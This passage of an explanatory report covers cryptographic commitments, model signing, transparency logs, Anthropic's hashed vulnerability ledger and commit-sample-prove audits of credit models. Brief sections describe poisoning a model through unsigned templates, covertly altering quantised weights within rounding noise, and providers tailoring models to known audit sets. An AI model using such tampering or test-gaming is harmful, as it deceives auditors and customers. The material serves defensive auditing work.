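In the KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, the commitment is g^p(s) for a secret number s. The vendor sends a similar commitment to the quotient 2X + 11, and the verifier checks that the two commitments are consistent at s. Anyone who knew s could fake this, because the equation would only have to hold at that one point. The people who generate the public values must therefore destroy s. This procedure is called a trusted set-up. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rely on a set-up with more than 75 participants, which works for every audit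 and is secure if at least one participant was honest. Their system can also use inner-product arguments (IPA), which extend Pedersen's formula to long lists and need no trusted set-up, but IPA proofs are longer and take more work to check.

| Scheme | Cost inside a proof | Trusted set-up | If the mathematics fails | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 with a salt | High | No | Binding fails if collisions become easy; hiding fails if someone can reverse the hash | Both properties should survive |
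| Poseidon with a salt | Low | No | As for SHA-256 | Both properties should survive |
| Pedersen | Medium | No | Binding fails; hiding holds | Binding fails |
| KZG with random blinding | Low if the proof system uses it | Yes | Binding fails; hiding holds | Binding fails |
| IPA with random blinding | Low if the proof system uses it | No | Binding fails; hiding holds | Binding fails |

A large quantum computer could find x, the discrete logarithm that links g and h. The owner of a Pedersen commitment made years earlier could then open it to any value, although the original content would stay hidden. The best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to find the 256-bit salt used in a salted hash.

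Hash functions can also fail through ordinary mathematics, and researchers tend to find collisions before they find a way to reverse the function. They produced a collision for SHA-1 in 2017, but nobody has found a practical way to reverse it. Old commitments hold up fairly well against collisions, because cheating on one requires a second file that matches an existing value, which is much harder than creating two matching files together. A SHA-256 commitment from 2026 would probably stay binding even if someone found collisions in 2040, provided the parties can prove its date. A hash is the safer choice for evidence that has to last as long as a mortgage, and a firm that needs Pedersen or KZG for its proofs can publish a hash alongside.

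### Sealing a model

A model usually consists of several files. The fictional vendor's model has weights, a configuration file, a list of input fields and the code that prepares an applicant's data. If the vendor seals only the weights, it could still swap the "income" and "debt" columns in the code and change applicants' scores.

The usual method is a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends putting the manifest into a canonical form and signing it as a whole, because separate signatures could become inconsistent with one another. The signature shows who made the manifest, which a bare commitment does not. The manifest can include a root hash, so other documents can refer to the whole model by one value. CoSAI advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, before an insider can alter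 the files, and customers to check the signature just before they load the model.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change, and the format works for models of any type and size. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. Customers have been slower to adopt it, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking signatures as models download is still a manual job.

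Many publishers also sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through the unsigned templates and metadata that accompany a model. Signing the whole bundle and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so because they treat templates as code they can keep editing. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an early draft of an internet standard, uses ECDSA signatures, which Sharif warns would not withstand quantum computers.

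The specification suits models that people can download, and its hashes have no salts. Nobody can guess a million private weights, but a short configuration file may have only a few thousand plausible versions, so its hash could reveal the architecture. If the vendor were secretly reselling a free public model, anyone could hash the public models and find the match. The lender might welcome that disclosure, but a vendor with legitimate secrets should salt each file's hash.

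In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) start sealing data and weights during training. At every step, their program records a hash of the data used and a short "sketch" of the weights, made by multiplying them by fixed matrices and hashing the result. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check them. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the running time. A sketch constrains the weights less than a full hash does, but Liu and Sharma argue that any change it misses must affect many weights, which makes a replay more likely to catch it. Their fast version assumes that trainers cannot tamper with a disguised program on their own machines, so its guarantee is weaker than cryptography usually gives.

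### Quantising and fine-tuning

Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run. The new file has a new hash, so a commitment to the original weights does not cover it. Ideally, a customer could check the new file by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026) found in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this often fails even when everyone is honest. They quantised the same weights on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, and the files differed in three of the four formats they tried because the machines rounded some sums differently. One compiler setting made the files match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

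Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models on the website Hugging Face. None recorded the build environment fully enough for an outsider to repeat the process with confidence. For four repositories with good documentation, they reproduced one file out of eight from the published information alone, and seven out of eight after they supplied the compiler setting and the exact number format of each block of weights. They could not exactly recreate the calibration statistics that guide the rounding. Their version was off by only about 0.006%, but using it changed 141 of one model's 335 blocks. A publisher therefore has to commit to the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment and the supporting files.

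Liu and Tsai show that it is risky for a customer to accept small differences. In a model with 1.1 billion quantised weights, a cheat could make almost 2 million small, scattered changes without exceeding the normal variation between machines. With a few well-chosen small changes, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Changes like these could pass a check like the one in Sharif's draft, which records the size of the rounding errors in each layer.

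Spot checks are also likely to miss rare changes. If m of N blocks are bad and a customer opens k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one bad block is at most km/N. If 10 of 1,048,576 blocks are bad, checking 1,000 gives a chance of less than 1%. For a 95% chance, the customer must check about 270,000.

These experiments used one program and mostly one family of language models, so the rates may not carry over to credit models. The invented vendor can avoid the problem by sealing the quantised file and running all the tests on it. Zero-knowledge proofs require the same care, because the circuits in ZkAudit round every weight to a whole multiple of a small fraction. If that fraction is 1/4,096, a weight of 0.0317 becomes 130/4,096, or about 0.03174. The vendor has to seal and use these rounded weights, or its proof will be about a slightly different model.

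Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, also requires a new commitment. It often changes only some of the layers, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for methods that measure and sign only the changed parts. Hashing each layer separately makes this possible. If a vendor retrains two layers of a 96-layer model, the other 94 hashes stay the same and an auditor can see which layers changed. If the hashes are salted, the vendor must reuse the old salts for the unchanged layers, or all 96 will look new. The 94 unchanged hashes don't show that the change was minor, since retraining two layers can alter every score.

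### Keeping the openings

The organisation that makes a commitment normally keeps the opening. For the invented supplier, roughly a million salts of 32 bytes each take up about 34 megabytes. The supplier could instead keep one 32-byte master key and derive each salt from the key and the record's number, but anyone who stole the key could then start guessing every record in the file.

If the supplier loses the salts, it can no longer show that its data match the commitment com, even if it still has every record. It also cannot make zero-knowledge proofs about the data, because the salt is one of the secret inputs. Losing the exact canonical file has the same effect. A dishonest supplier might claim to have lost a salt to avoid opening a damaging record, and nobody could tell whether the claim was true, so the contract should specify the consequences of a failure to open.

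The lender also faces a risk if the vendor goes bankrupt and closes down, because years of loan decisions may be tied to a commitment that nobody can open. The vendor can deposit a copy of the opening with a third party, but a custodian who holds the salts could run the six-minute search on any leaf hashes it sees. It is safer to split each salt into two random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined, and to leave one with a law firm and the other with an auditor. Other schemes split a salt into three parts, any two of which are enough to recover it, so the salt is not lost if one custodian loses its part.

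A leaked salt does not weaken binding, but it stops the commitment from hiding data that can be guessed, such as birth dates and postcodes. It hardly matters for the vendor's weights, which nobody can guess even with the salt.

Sometimes the supplier will want to destroy a salt, for instance after deleting a borrower's record. Nobody can then use the leaf that remains in the tree to check guesses about the record. This works only if the supplier drew each salt separately, because it could regenerate a salt derived from a master key.

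## Publishing, dating and opening commitments

If the invented vendor computes a commitment to its credit model in March and shows it to nobody, the commitment proves nothing. If the lender complains in June that the scores have changed, the vendor can compute a new com from whatever model it is running by then and say that it dates from March. Binding stops the vendor from opening one value to two models, but not from choosing between two values that nobody else has seen. The vendor therefore has to give the value to somebody else, and its choice of recipient determines who can rely on the value later.

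### Sending the value to the other side

The cheapest method is to email the 64-character hash to the lender in a signed message that names the model version and the hash function. The lender signs a reply. Each firm can then prove to a court which value the other accepted, which is usually enough for a dispute between the two.

The commitment is weaker evidence for anyone else. A regulator who gets involved a year later has to rely on the two firms for the date, and both may want an earlier one, for instance if they started using the model before they had tested it. Their signatures don't prove the date, because a signer can enter any date. The vendor could also send one value to the lender and a different one to the regulator, and describe both as the model in use since March. Each value would match its own file, so neither recipient would notice the difference until they compared the values.

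### Timestamps

A timestamping service can certify the date. The vendor sends com to the service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The vendor keeps the signed result, called a token. The service learns nothing about the model. Anyone who has the service's public key can check the token years later.

The token proves that com existed by that time. The model itself may be much older, and the vendor may have obtained tokens for ten other models on the same day. A dishonest service, or a thief with its key, can also sign a false date. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed that the service include a hash of earlier tokens in each new one, so that nobody can insert a backdated token without changing all the later ones. Their company began printing a weekly hash of its records in the *New York Times* in 1995. To rewrite those records undetected, a forger would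 have to alter newspapers in libraries. A firm that wants something simpler can get tokens from two unrelated services.

### How a log exposes deletions and double versions

A transparency log is a public append-only record in which readers can detect deletions and changes. It is usually a Merkle tree with the entries in order of arrival. The operator regularly signs the root and the number of entries. A firm that submits a commitment gets a receipt, which contains the hashes needed to compute a signed root from its entry.

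Suppose a log has four entries with leaf hashes a, b, c and d. Leaving out the prefixes that separate leaves from parents, its root is

R4 = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

A week later there are four more entries, and the operator signs a new root:

R8 = H(R4 ‖ N), where N = H(H(e ‖ f) ‖ H(g ‖ h))

A lender that saved R4 asks the operator for the 32-byte value N, hashes R4 and N together, and checks that the result is R8. If it is, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted b, it could not feasibly find an N that hashes with the old R4 to give the new root. This check is called a consistency proof. It takes a few more hashes when the number of entries is not a power of two, but only about 20 even for a million entries.

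The operator could still cheat by keeping two trees, one for the lender with the vendor's first value as entry 6 and one for the regulator with a different value there. Each tree would pass every consistency check. But if the lender and the regulator compare their signed roots for eight entries, they will find, and can prove to anyone, that the operator has signed two incompatible histories.

Readers who have never heard of each other are unlikely to compare roots, so some logs use witnesses. A witness is an independent party that follows the log and signs a root only if it extends the last one the witness signed. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept a root only if at least three witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The operator therefore cannot get readers to accept two conflicting versions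 unless a witness is dishonest or compromised.

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. Companies that issue security certificates for websites submit them to public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested.

### SCITT and its current state

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has extended this idea to other products under the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe the procedure, which would work as follows for the invented vendor:

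1. The vendor writes a statement that names itself as issuer and the credit model as subject, puts com in it and signs it.
2. The log service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which it must also publish in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt.
4. The vendor sends the lender the statement with the receipt attached. The lender can check both without contacting the service.

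If a document is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can register a hash of it instead. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the pattern of entries may still let outsiders work out the order in which a firm built, signed and uploaded its products.

They also acknowledge that registration has limits. An issuer can register a false statement, and the receipt proves only that the issuer made it. An issuer can also register some statements and leave out others. They say customers should refuse any statement without a receipt from a log the customers trust, which makes unregistered statements useless but does not reveal them.

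A log can also lose entries for legitimate reasons. If someone steals a service's signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. A vendor should therefore keep its signed statements and register important ones in two logs. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) points out that customers may be unable to check an old receipt if the service stops publishing the public key needed to verify it. A lender with 25-year mortgages should save that key along with the receipt.

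Most of the core documents are finished. Birkholz and colleagues' architecture and the receipt format in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) became published standards in June 2026. A standard for signing a hash in place of a document followed on 13 July. The API for submitting statements and fetching receipts had approval but was still waiting for final editing in August.

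The group's future is less clear. According to IETF (2026) slides for a meeting in Vienna on 24 July, the group could wind down after finishing its current work, adopt a new charter, or keep a list of uses for other groups to develop. One proposed use came from CoEvolution, an EU-funded project that wants to register a "bill of materials" for AI models, with separate signed documents for the datasets, the risk report and the assessments.

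The slides also report interoperability tests in which testers registered one signed statement in two independently run logs, and both receipts verified. But the seven parties had each devised their own rules for turning a record into bytes. The testers discovered, for example, that one system hashed the raw bytes of an identifier instead of its text form. SCITT standardises the envelope and the receipt but not the record inside, so the invented vendor and supplier would still have to agree on a canonical form for it.

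### Anthropic's ledger of security flaws

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company could not describe most of them publicly, because doing so before they were fixed would help attackers. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it was publishing hashes of the details of many flaws and would reveal those details once the flaws were fixed.

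Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the hashes the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They also noted that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which could be empty.

Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224 for their commitments. Even preparing two documents with the same hash in advance would take about 2^112 attempts, so the commitments were safe.

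Anthropic soon moved from a few hashes in a post to a public ledger. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list about the ledger on 23 May, when it had up to 1,611 entries. By 2 November it had 7,349 (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger covers flaws that AI models found in other people's software, so it contains no commitments to weights or training data. But like the invented vendor, Anthropic wants people to believe in something it cannot yet show them.

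Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out the rules. Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a JSON document in canonical form. The document contains:

- the finding's identifier, title and class of bug
- the software project, the exact version of its code and the location of the flaw
- the times at which the finding was discovered and the record created
- the severity ratings given by Claude and by an outside security firm
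- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- the SHA-256 hash of a file that demonstrates the flaw

Fields that were unknown or left out at the time of hashing hold the value null. The company then releases the details in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the flaw | The hash and a commitment date |
| After the company sends its report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
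| After the disclosure period ends | Also the identifier, project and class of bug, with a page that normally includes the sealed document |

The list of sealed fields includes no salt. This probably does little harm for a full report, since a guesser would have to reproduce a long description word for word, and anyone who could do that would already know about the flaw. An entry with null in place of the description and technical details would be much easier to guess. The identifier adds some protection. Identifiers such as ANT-2026-87DJGDRB end in eight characters, and if these are chosen at random from 32 symbols, there are 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possible endings. An attacker who had guessed everything else could try them all in under 20 minutes at a billion hashes a second. A 256-bit salt would remove the problem with almost no extra work.

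### Checking an opened entry

To check an entry properly, a reader has to start before the company opens it:

1. Save a copy of the ledger while the entry is still sealed.
2. When the entry opens, follow its identifier to the finding's page and download the JSON document.
3. Compute the hash of the unedited file, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512 finding.json`.
4. Compare the result with the hash in the saved copy.

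A reader who skips the first step can check only that the document matches the current ledger on the same website.

The commitment dates do not solve this, because they come from the company's own records. Anthropic acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An entry dated 1 June might have a hash from August. Only an outsider's copy can show that a hash existed by a certain day. Coopersmith's message is outside evidence of roughly how many entries there were in May, but it reproduces none of the hashes, so it cannot date any particular one. The ledger page includes a checksum of each complete snapshot. Sending a snapshot's checksum to a timestamping service or a transparency log would date all its entries at once.

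The sealed severity ratings have a similar weakness. Sealing them stops the company from quietly changing a rating later, and if the outside firm revises its view, the finding's page shows both the old rating and the new one. This matters because outside firms often disagreed with Claude's top ratings. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical and outside firms then reviewed, the firms agreed on 170, or 56%. But a document that contains the firm's rating must date from after the firm's review, so its hash cannot prove that Claude's rating came first.

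A company can also retire an entry without ever opening it. Under the rules in Anthropic's guide, hashes stay on the ledger permanently, but the company can mark one as withdrawn or as a duplicate. If it does so before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash and the commitment date. Some withdrawals have good reasons; for example, editing a record gives it a new hash and therefore a new entry. But the same rule would let a company withdraw its false alarms unopened, and readers could then count them but not find out what was wrong with them.

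The November update illustrates the rule. Three of the published totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, were lower than in October. The company explained that it had marked many reported findings as duplicates and stopped counting them. The entries for the duplicates remained.

### What critics asked and what has opened since

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026) compared the early announcements to a "highlight reel". Outsiders could see some impressive successes but not how often the model had reported flaws in sound code. A tool that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them.

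According to figures the company has since published, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. This answers much of the criticism, but the company gives priority to more severe findings, so the rate may not apply to the rest. The ledger cannot settle the matter because it includes only findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Its 7,349 entries equal about 19% of the 37,966 candidate findings the models had produced, and a reader who opened every entry would still not know how many of the other candidates were false alarms.

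In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch. Ten findings had passed the company's 90-day limit and were still sealed, and 168 more would reach it within a month. The ledger showed only 27 fixed findings and had not changed since launch. It omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw in the first announcement with a number in the public catalogue of software flaws. It gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them.

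By November the page disclosed much more, including CVE-2026-4747. It listed about 95 catalogue numbers for flaws in well-known software such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. Maintainers had repaired 629 flaws, up from 97 in May. A repair is better evidence that a flaw is real than a matching hash, because the maintainer has looked at the code and has no stake in the company's reputation. But 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that the company had reported. Maintainers are also likely to repair the clearest and most serious flaws first, so the sealed entries may not be as good.

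One opened finding also shows why readers should keep old copies. Garrity linked to a flaw in the publishing software Ghost under the identifier ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. In November the ledger page listed the same flaw under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Because the identifier is part of the sealed document, the two documents must have different hashes. The rules allow this, since one finding may be a duplicate of the other, but someone who saw only the later page would not know to look up the earlier identifier.

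An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a sealed entry is overdue. The time limit runs from the date the company reports the flaw, and the published rules do not list that date among the details shown for sealed entries. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the limit to 30 days for the more severe ones and 45 days for the rest. It also allows extensions, a further wait after a repair, and other changes in unusual circumstances. This flexibility makes sense for security flaws, since opening an entry on a fixed date could help attackers break into unrepaired systems, but a vendor of credit models seldom has such a reason for delay.

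### Making selective opening visible

Suppose the invented vendor wants to look good at forecasting. In January it publishes 41 commitments, one for each default rate from 1.0% to 5.0% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. The actual rate turns out to be 3.4%. The vendor opens the commitment to 3.4%, with a valid timestamp from January, and never mentions the other 40. The hash, salt and date are all correct, but the opened commitment is not evidence of forecasting skill, because the vendor committed to every rate in the range.

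The lender can protect itself by requiring the vendor to commit to its whole set of forecasts. The vendor puts them all in a Merkle tree and registers one signed statement with the root, the number of entries and the date it will open them. If the vendor states that there are 41 entries and opens only one, everyone can see that 40 remain unopened. A vendor that states one entry has only one forecast to open. The lender must also refuse forecasts from outside the registered set, or the vendor could register 41 separate sets of one.

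For records that accumulate over time, such as monthly test reports, the vendor should number the entries without gaps. It should register one every month, even if it only says "no test this month", because otherwise a missing report looks the same as a month without a test. If the vendor opens all twelve reports except number 7 at the end of the year, the lender knows which one is missing and can assume the worst about it. When the vendor corrects a report, it should register the correction under a new number that refers to the old one, and open both.

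The opening date should depend on something the lender can observe, so "ninety days after registration" is better than "ninety days after our internal review". If the vendor needs more time, it can register the extension and the reason for it before the deadline.

These rules work only if the vendor cannot choose what belongs in the set. If it registers test reports after seeing the results, it can run twenty tests and number only the three good ones, and the numbering will show no gaps. Medical journals had the same problem with drug trials, and since 2005 many have refused to publish trials that the researchers did not register before enrolling patients. The lender can likewise accept only results from tests that the vendor registered before running them. The vendor can still run the tests privately before registering them, using any test data it already has.

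## Drawing test data after the model is sealed

To stop the vendor from tailoring the model to the test, the lender has to use test data that the vendor did not have when it sealed the model. A zero-knowledge proof does not enforce this, because it covers only the people in the audit set S.

A provider that knows the audit set in advance can tailor its model to that set. Luck and colleagues were able to certify such a model, which was over 99% accurate in the audit but under 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind.

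An honest vendor can have a milder form of this problem. Many test sets are on the public internet, where developers may collect them as training data without noticing. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey estimating that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million test examples to closed language models by testing the models through their online services.

### Commit, sample, prove

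Luck and colleagues propose a protocol that they call commit-sample-prove. For the invented lender and vendor, it works as follows:

1. The vendor seals its model h and sends com to the lender.
2. The lender draws n labelled examples at random from the population it cares about and sends them to the vendor.
3. The vendor proves in zero knowledge that the model behind com passes f on those examples.
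4. The lender checks the proof and accepts or rejects the model.

Because com is binding, the vendor cannot adjust the model after step 2. The test then works like an opinion poll. The model is fixed and the sample is random, so ordinary statistical methods can estimate how far the measured error is likely to be from the true error.

The guarantee depends on the lender keeping the examples secret until the vendor has sealed the model. If an employee leaks them earlier, the proof will still verify, and nobody will be able to detect the leak from it.

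The vendor may suspect the lender of picking hard cases. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes an early protocol in which the customer also commits to the test set, and only then reveals the examples. Both sides put money in escrow. If the model misses the agreed accuracy, the provider forfeits twice what the examples cost to obtain. If it meets the target, the customer pays twice the cost of the proofs. The provider also deposits a much larger stake for each model, which makes it expensive to enter under many names.

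The lender and vendor can use the coin flip over a distance to choose test records. The lender puts a large pool of salted records in a Merkle tree and sends the vendor the root. The vendor seals its model. Each firm then commits to a random number, both open their numbers, and the sum determines which records to use. Neither firm can steer the choice, and the lender opens only the chosen records, so the rest remain unseen and can be used in later tests.

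### What the lender can conclude from a pass

A sample cannot distinguish a true error rate of 5.0% from one of 5.1%. Luck and colleagues therefore use a "relaxed" form of soundness, which leaves a gap between the models that should pass and the models that should fail. Let t be the allowed error and d a margin for chance variation in the sample. The model passes if its measured error is at most t + d, and the lender may conclude that its true error is at most t + 2d.

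With t = 5%, d = 0.02 and n = 10,000, the pass mark is a measured error of 7%:

| True error | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| At most 5% | Passes, except with a chance of at most 0.0007 |
| Between 5% and 9% | May pass or fail |
| Above 9% | Fails, except with a chance of at most 0.0007 |

The figure of 0.0007 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For a model that does not depend on the sample, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by d or more is at most

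2exp(−2nd²) = 2exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = 2exp(−8) ≈ 0.0007

This bound limits how often a bad model passes, but it doesn't limit the share of passing models that are bad. If 1,000 vendors each submitted a model with a true error above 9%, fewer than one would pass on average. But if nobody submitted a good model, any model that passed would be bad.

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples for the same bound, because the formula squares d. With d = 0.01 and the same 10,000 examples, the bound rises to 2exp(−2), or about 0.27, which is too high to be useful. To get back to 2exp(−8), the lender needs 40,000 examples. The size of the population doesn't matter, so a national bank needs no more examples than a small lender.

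The lender should set the pass mark by subtracting d from the highest true error it can tolerate. If that error is 15% and d is 0.02, the pass mark has to be 13%. A lender that sets the pass mark at 15% may end up with a model whose true error is 17%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it requires many more examples than necessary when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 2,000 examples give the same protection in the 5% and 9% case. Using fewer examples saves money because the vendor has to prove the model's result on each one. Kang and colleagues put the cost for a small image-recognition network at about 17 cents per example, or $2,495 for 14,979 examples. Proofs for a typical credit model should be cheaper, since such models are usually much smaller.

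Fairness tests need more data, because the lender has to estimate a rate for each group. For the difference in approval rates between two groups, Luck and colleagues set the pass mark at t + 2d, and a pass then shows that the true difference is at most t + 4d. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most

4exp(−2md²)

where m is the size of the smaller group. The invented model's measured gap of 0.06 came from 1,000 people in each group. At that size, keeping the chance of error to about 0.001 requires d = 0.063, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.19.

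By this bound, the lender would need 40,000 people in the smaller group to estimate the gap to within 0.02. If one applicant in ten belongs to that group, a simple random sample would have to include about 400,000 people. Drawing 40,000 from each group separately would reduce the total to 80,000. The test needs no repayment records, so the lender can include recent applicants and people it refused.

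### The review of nine earlier schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for auditing hidden models and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to a provider that knows the test data in advance.

Three of the six are exposed as designed. Confidential-PROFITT checks the fairness of decision trees on data that the provider chooses. P2NIA lets the provider generate the test data. Confidential-DPproof certifies a training method meant to limit what a model reveals about any one person, but the provider chooses the training records. The other three, which prove the accuracy of decision trees, image networks and a longer processing pipeline, are exposed if the auditor follows their papers' suggestion to use a public dataset.

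Of the three schemes that held up, the one by Kang and colleagues has the provider seal the model before the test data is drawn. OATH can continue its fairness checks on customers' real queries, and FairProof gives each customer a certificate for their own case. Even these schemes establish facts only about the cases they check.

Luck and colleagues stress that they did not break the cryptography in any of these schemes. Some of the papers don't specify when the provider sees the test data, so the verdicts on them depend partly on interpretation. Because the nine are illustrations rather than a random sample, six out of nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

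The repair is easy for the three accuracy schemes because their proofs fit directly into step 3 of commit-sample-prove. It doesn't work for Confidential-DPproof, because the privacy guarantee concerns the training records and can't be tested on a fresh sample of other people.

### Who can supply fresh records

A test of accuracy needs records of people whose repayment outcomes are known, and these are harder to find than the protocol implies. The hypothetical data supplier has plenty, but it has already sold them to the vendor. It could hold some back for testing, but it also wants the vendor's next order. The lender has the best reason to test properly, and it can use records of its own past borrowers if it is willing to show the vendor the ones it draws.

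One safeguard is to test the model on loans whose outcomes become known only after the vendor seals it. The vendor cannot have used those outcomes to build the model, even if it has seen the applications. The drawback is that the lender has to wait. If a loan counts as bad after three missed monthly payments, the lender needs at least three months from making the loan to identify a bad one, and usually much longer to be sure that a loan is good.

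The lender's own records also leave out everyone it refused. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using 1,967 small loans in Spain that the online lender Monedo had approved at random. Of the applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% turned out to be bad risks, compared with 66% of those it approved at random.

A model tested only on accepted applicants therefore looks better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how well their models ranked borrowers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates based on accepted applicants were typically off by about 0.12. The data come from one lender with very high default rates, so the error may be smaller for a bank that rejects few applicants.

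Approving applicants at random solves the problem, but few lenders would want to pay for it. At Monedo's rate, 10,000 random approvals would produce about 6,600 bad loans. If the average loan were $375, the figure Kozodoi and colleagues use in their profit estimates, those loans would total about $2.5 million. With 2,000 approvals, the total would be about $0.5 million. This difference is a good reason to do the exact calculation before choosing n.

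Kozodoi and colleagues offer a cheaper method. An earlier model estimates each refused applicant's chance of default, and a computer uses those chances to assign random outcomes many times and averages the results. The typical error of the estimate fell from 0.12 to 0.01. But if the vendor proved its error rate on these simulated outcomes, the result would partly reflect how closely its model agrees with the earlier one, so the lender should label it as an estimate and keep it separate from results on real repayments.

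*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no test data. It repeatedly makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the model's errors on the training data grow. Models whose errors grow little tend to do better on new cases. For one image network, a zero-knowledge proof of this measure took 89 minutes, whereas the paper estimates that proving the whole training run would take over 118,000 hours. The measure gives no error rate, so the lender could use it as an additional warning sign but not to decide whether the error is below 9%. The method also assumes that somebody has authenticated the training records.

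### Why a revealed audit set is used up

In step 2 the vendor sees all the examples. It may train its next model on them, deliberately or because an engineer adds them to a folder of training data. The next model then depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. The lender has to draw new examples for every new version of the model.

A vendor that fails may also try again with another model. If the lender draws a fresh sample each time, the chance that at least one of ten bad models passes is at most 10 × 0.0007, or 0.7%. The lender should count the attempts, because after 1,000 of them this limit would be 67%.

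The lender can reuse examples if the vendor never sees them and learns only the results, though some protection is lost. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if k bits are enough to describe everything the vendor has learned, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2^k times the original chance. The vendor could have learned at most 2^k different things, and it would respond to each with a particular model. Each of those models has at most the original chance of a wrong verdict, and adding these chances gives the bound.

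A pass or fail verdict is one bit, so each verdict doubles the limit of 2exp(−8). After five verdicts the limit is 32 times as large, or about 2%, and after ten it is 1,024 times as large, or about 69%. A bigger audit set can make up for this. With about 18,700 examples instead of 10,000, a test that follows ten earlier verdicts is as reliable as the first one was.

The same reasoning gives a better result if testing stops at the first pass. The vendor can then reach its tenth attempt only by failing nine times, so what it has learned doesn't help it choose among models. The total chance over ten attempts is again at most 0.7%.

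An exact score reveals much more than a pass-or-fail result. The number of errors among 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so one exact score could raise the limit by a factor of 10,001 and make it worthless. These are worst cases, and a vendor would rarely learn so much from a score, but the lender loses little by reporting only "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues also describe adding random noise to the answers, which allows many more questions.

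Rajore and colleagues compared three ways to test a hidden model on hidden examples. For Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and 5,153 test examples, they report:

| Method | Time per example | Data sent in total |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 25.5 gigabytes |
| Secure enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 25.5 gigabytes |
| Joint computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

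The enclave added about 1% to the time. Joint computation took over 200 times as long, and it assumed that both sides followed the protocol. Even for BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, joint computation required sending about 1,400 gigabytes for 1,821 examples. An enclave is the more practical choice unless the two firms refuse to trust any chip maker.

When test examples are hidden, the vendor cannot check whether their labels are right. Rajore and colleagues therefore want an auditor to be able to inspect the quality of a private test set. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that a company or regulator could run private tests, using a hash to commit to the test set. A financial regulator could do this for credit models, and no single lender would have to gather all the records.

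### When the lender's applicants are different

The guarantee covers the population from which the lender or auditor drew the sample. Suppose the invented model is wrong about 4% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones:

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population sampled | 90% | 10% | 5.6% |
| The lender's applicants | 60% | 40% | 10.4% |

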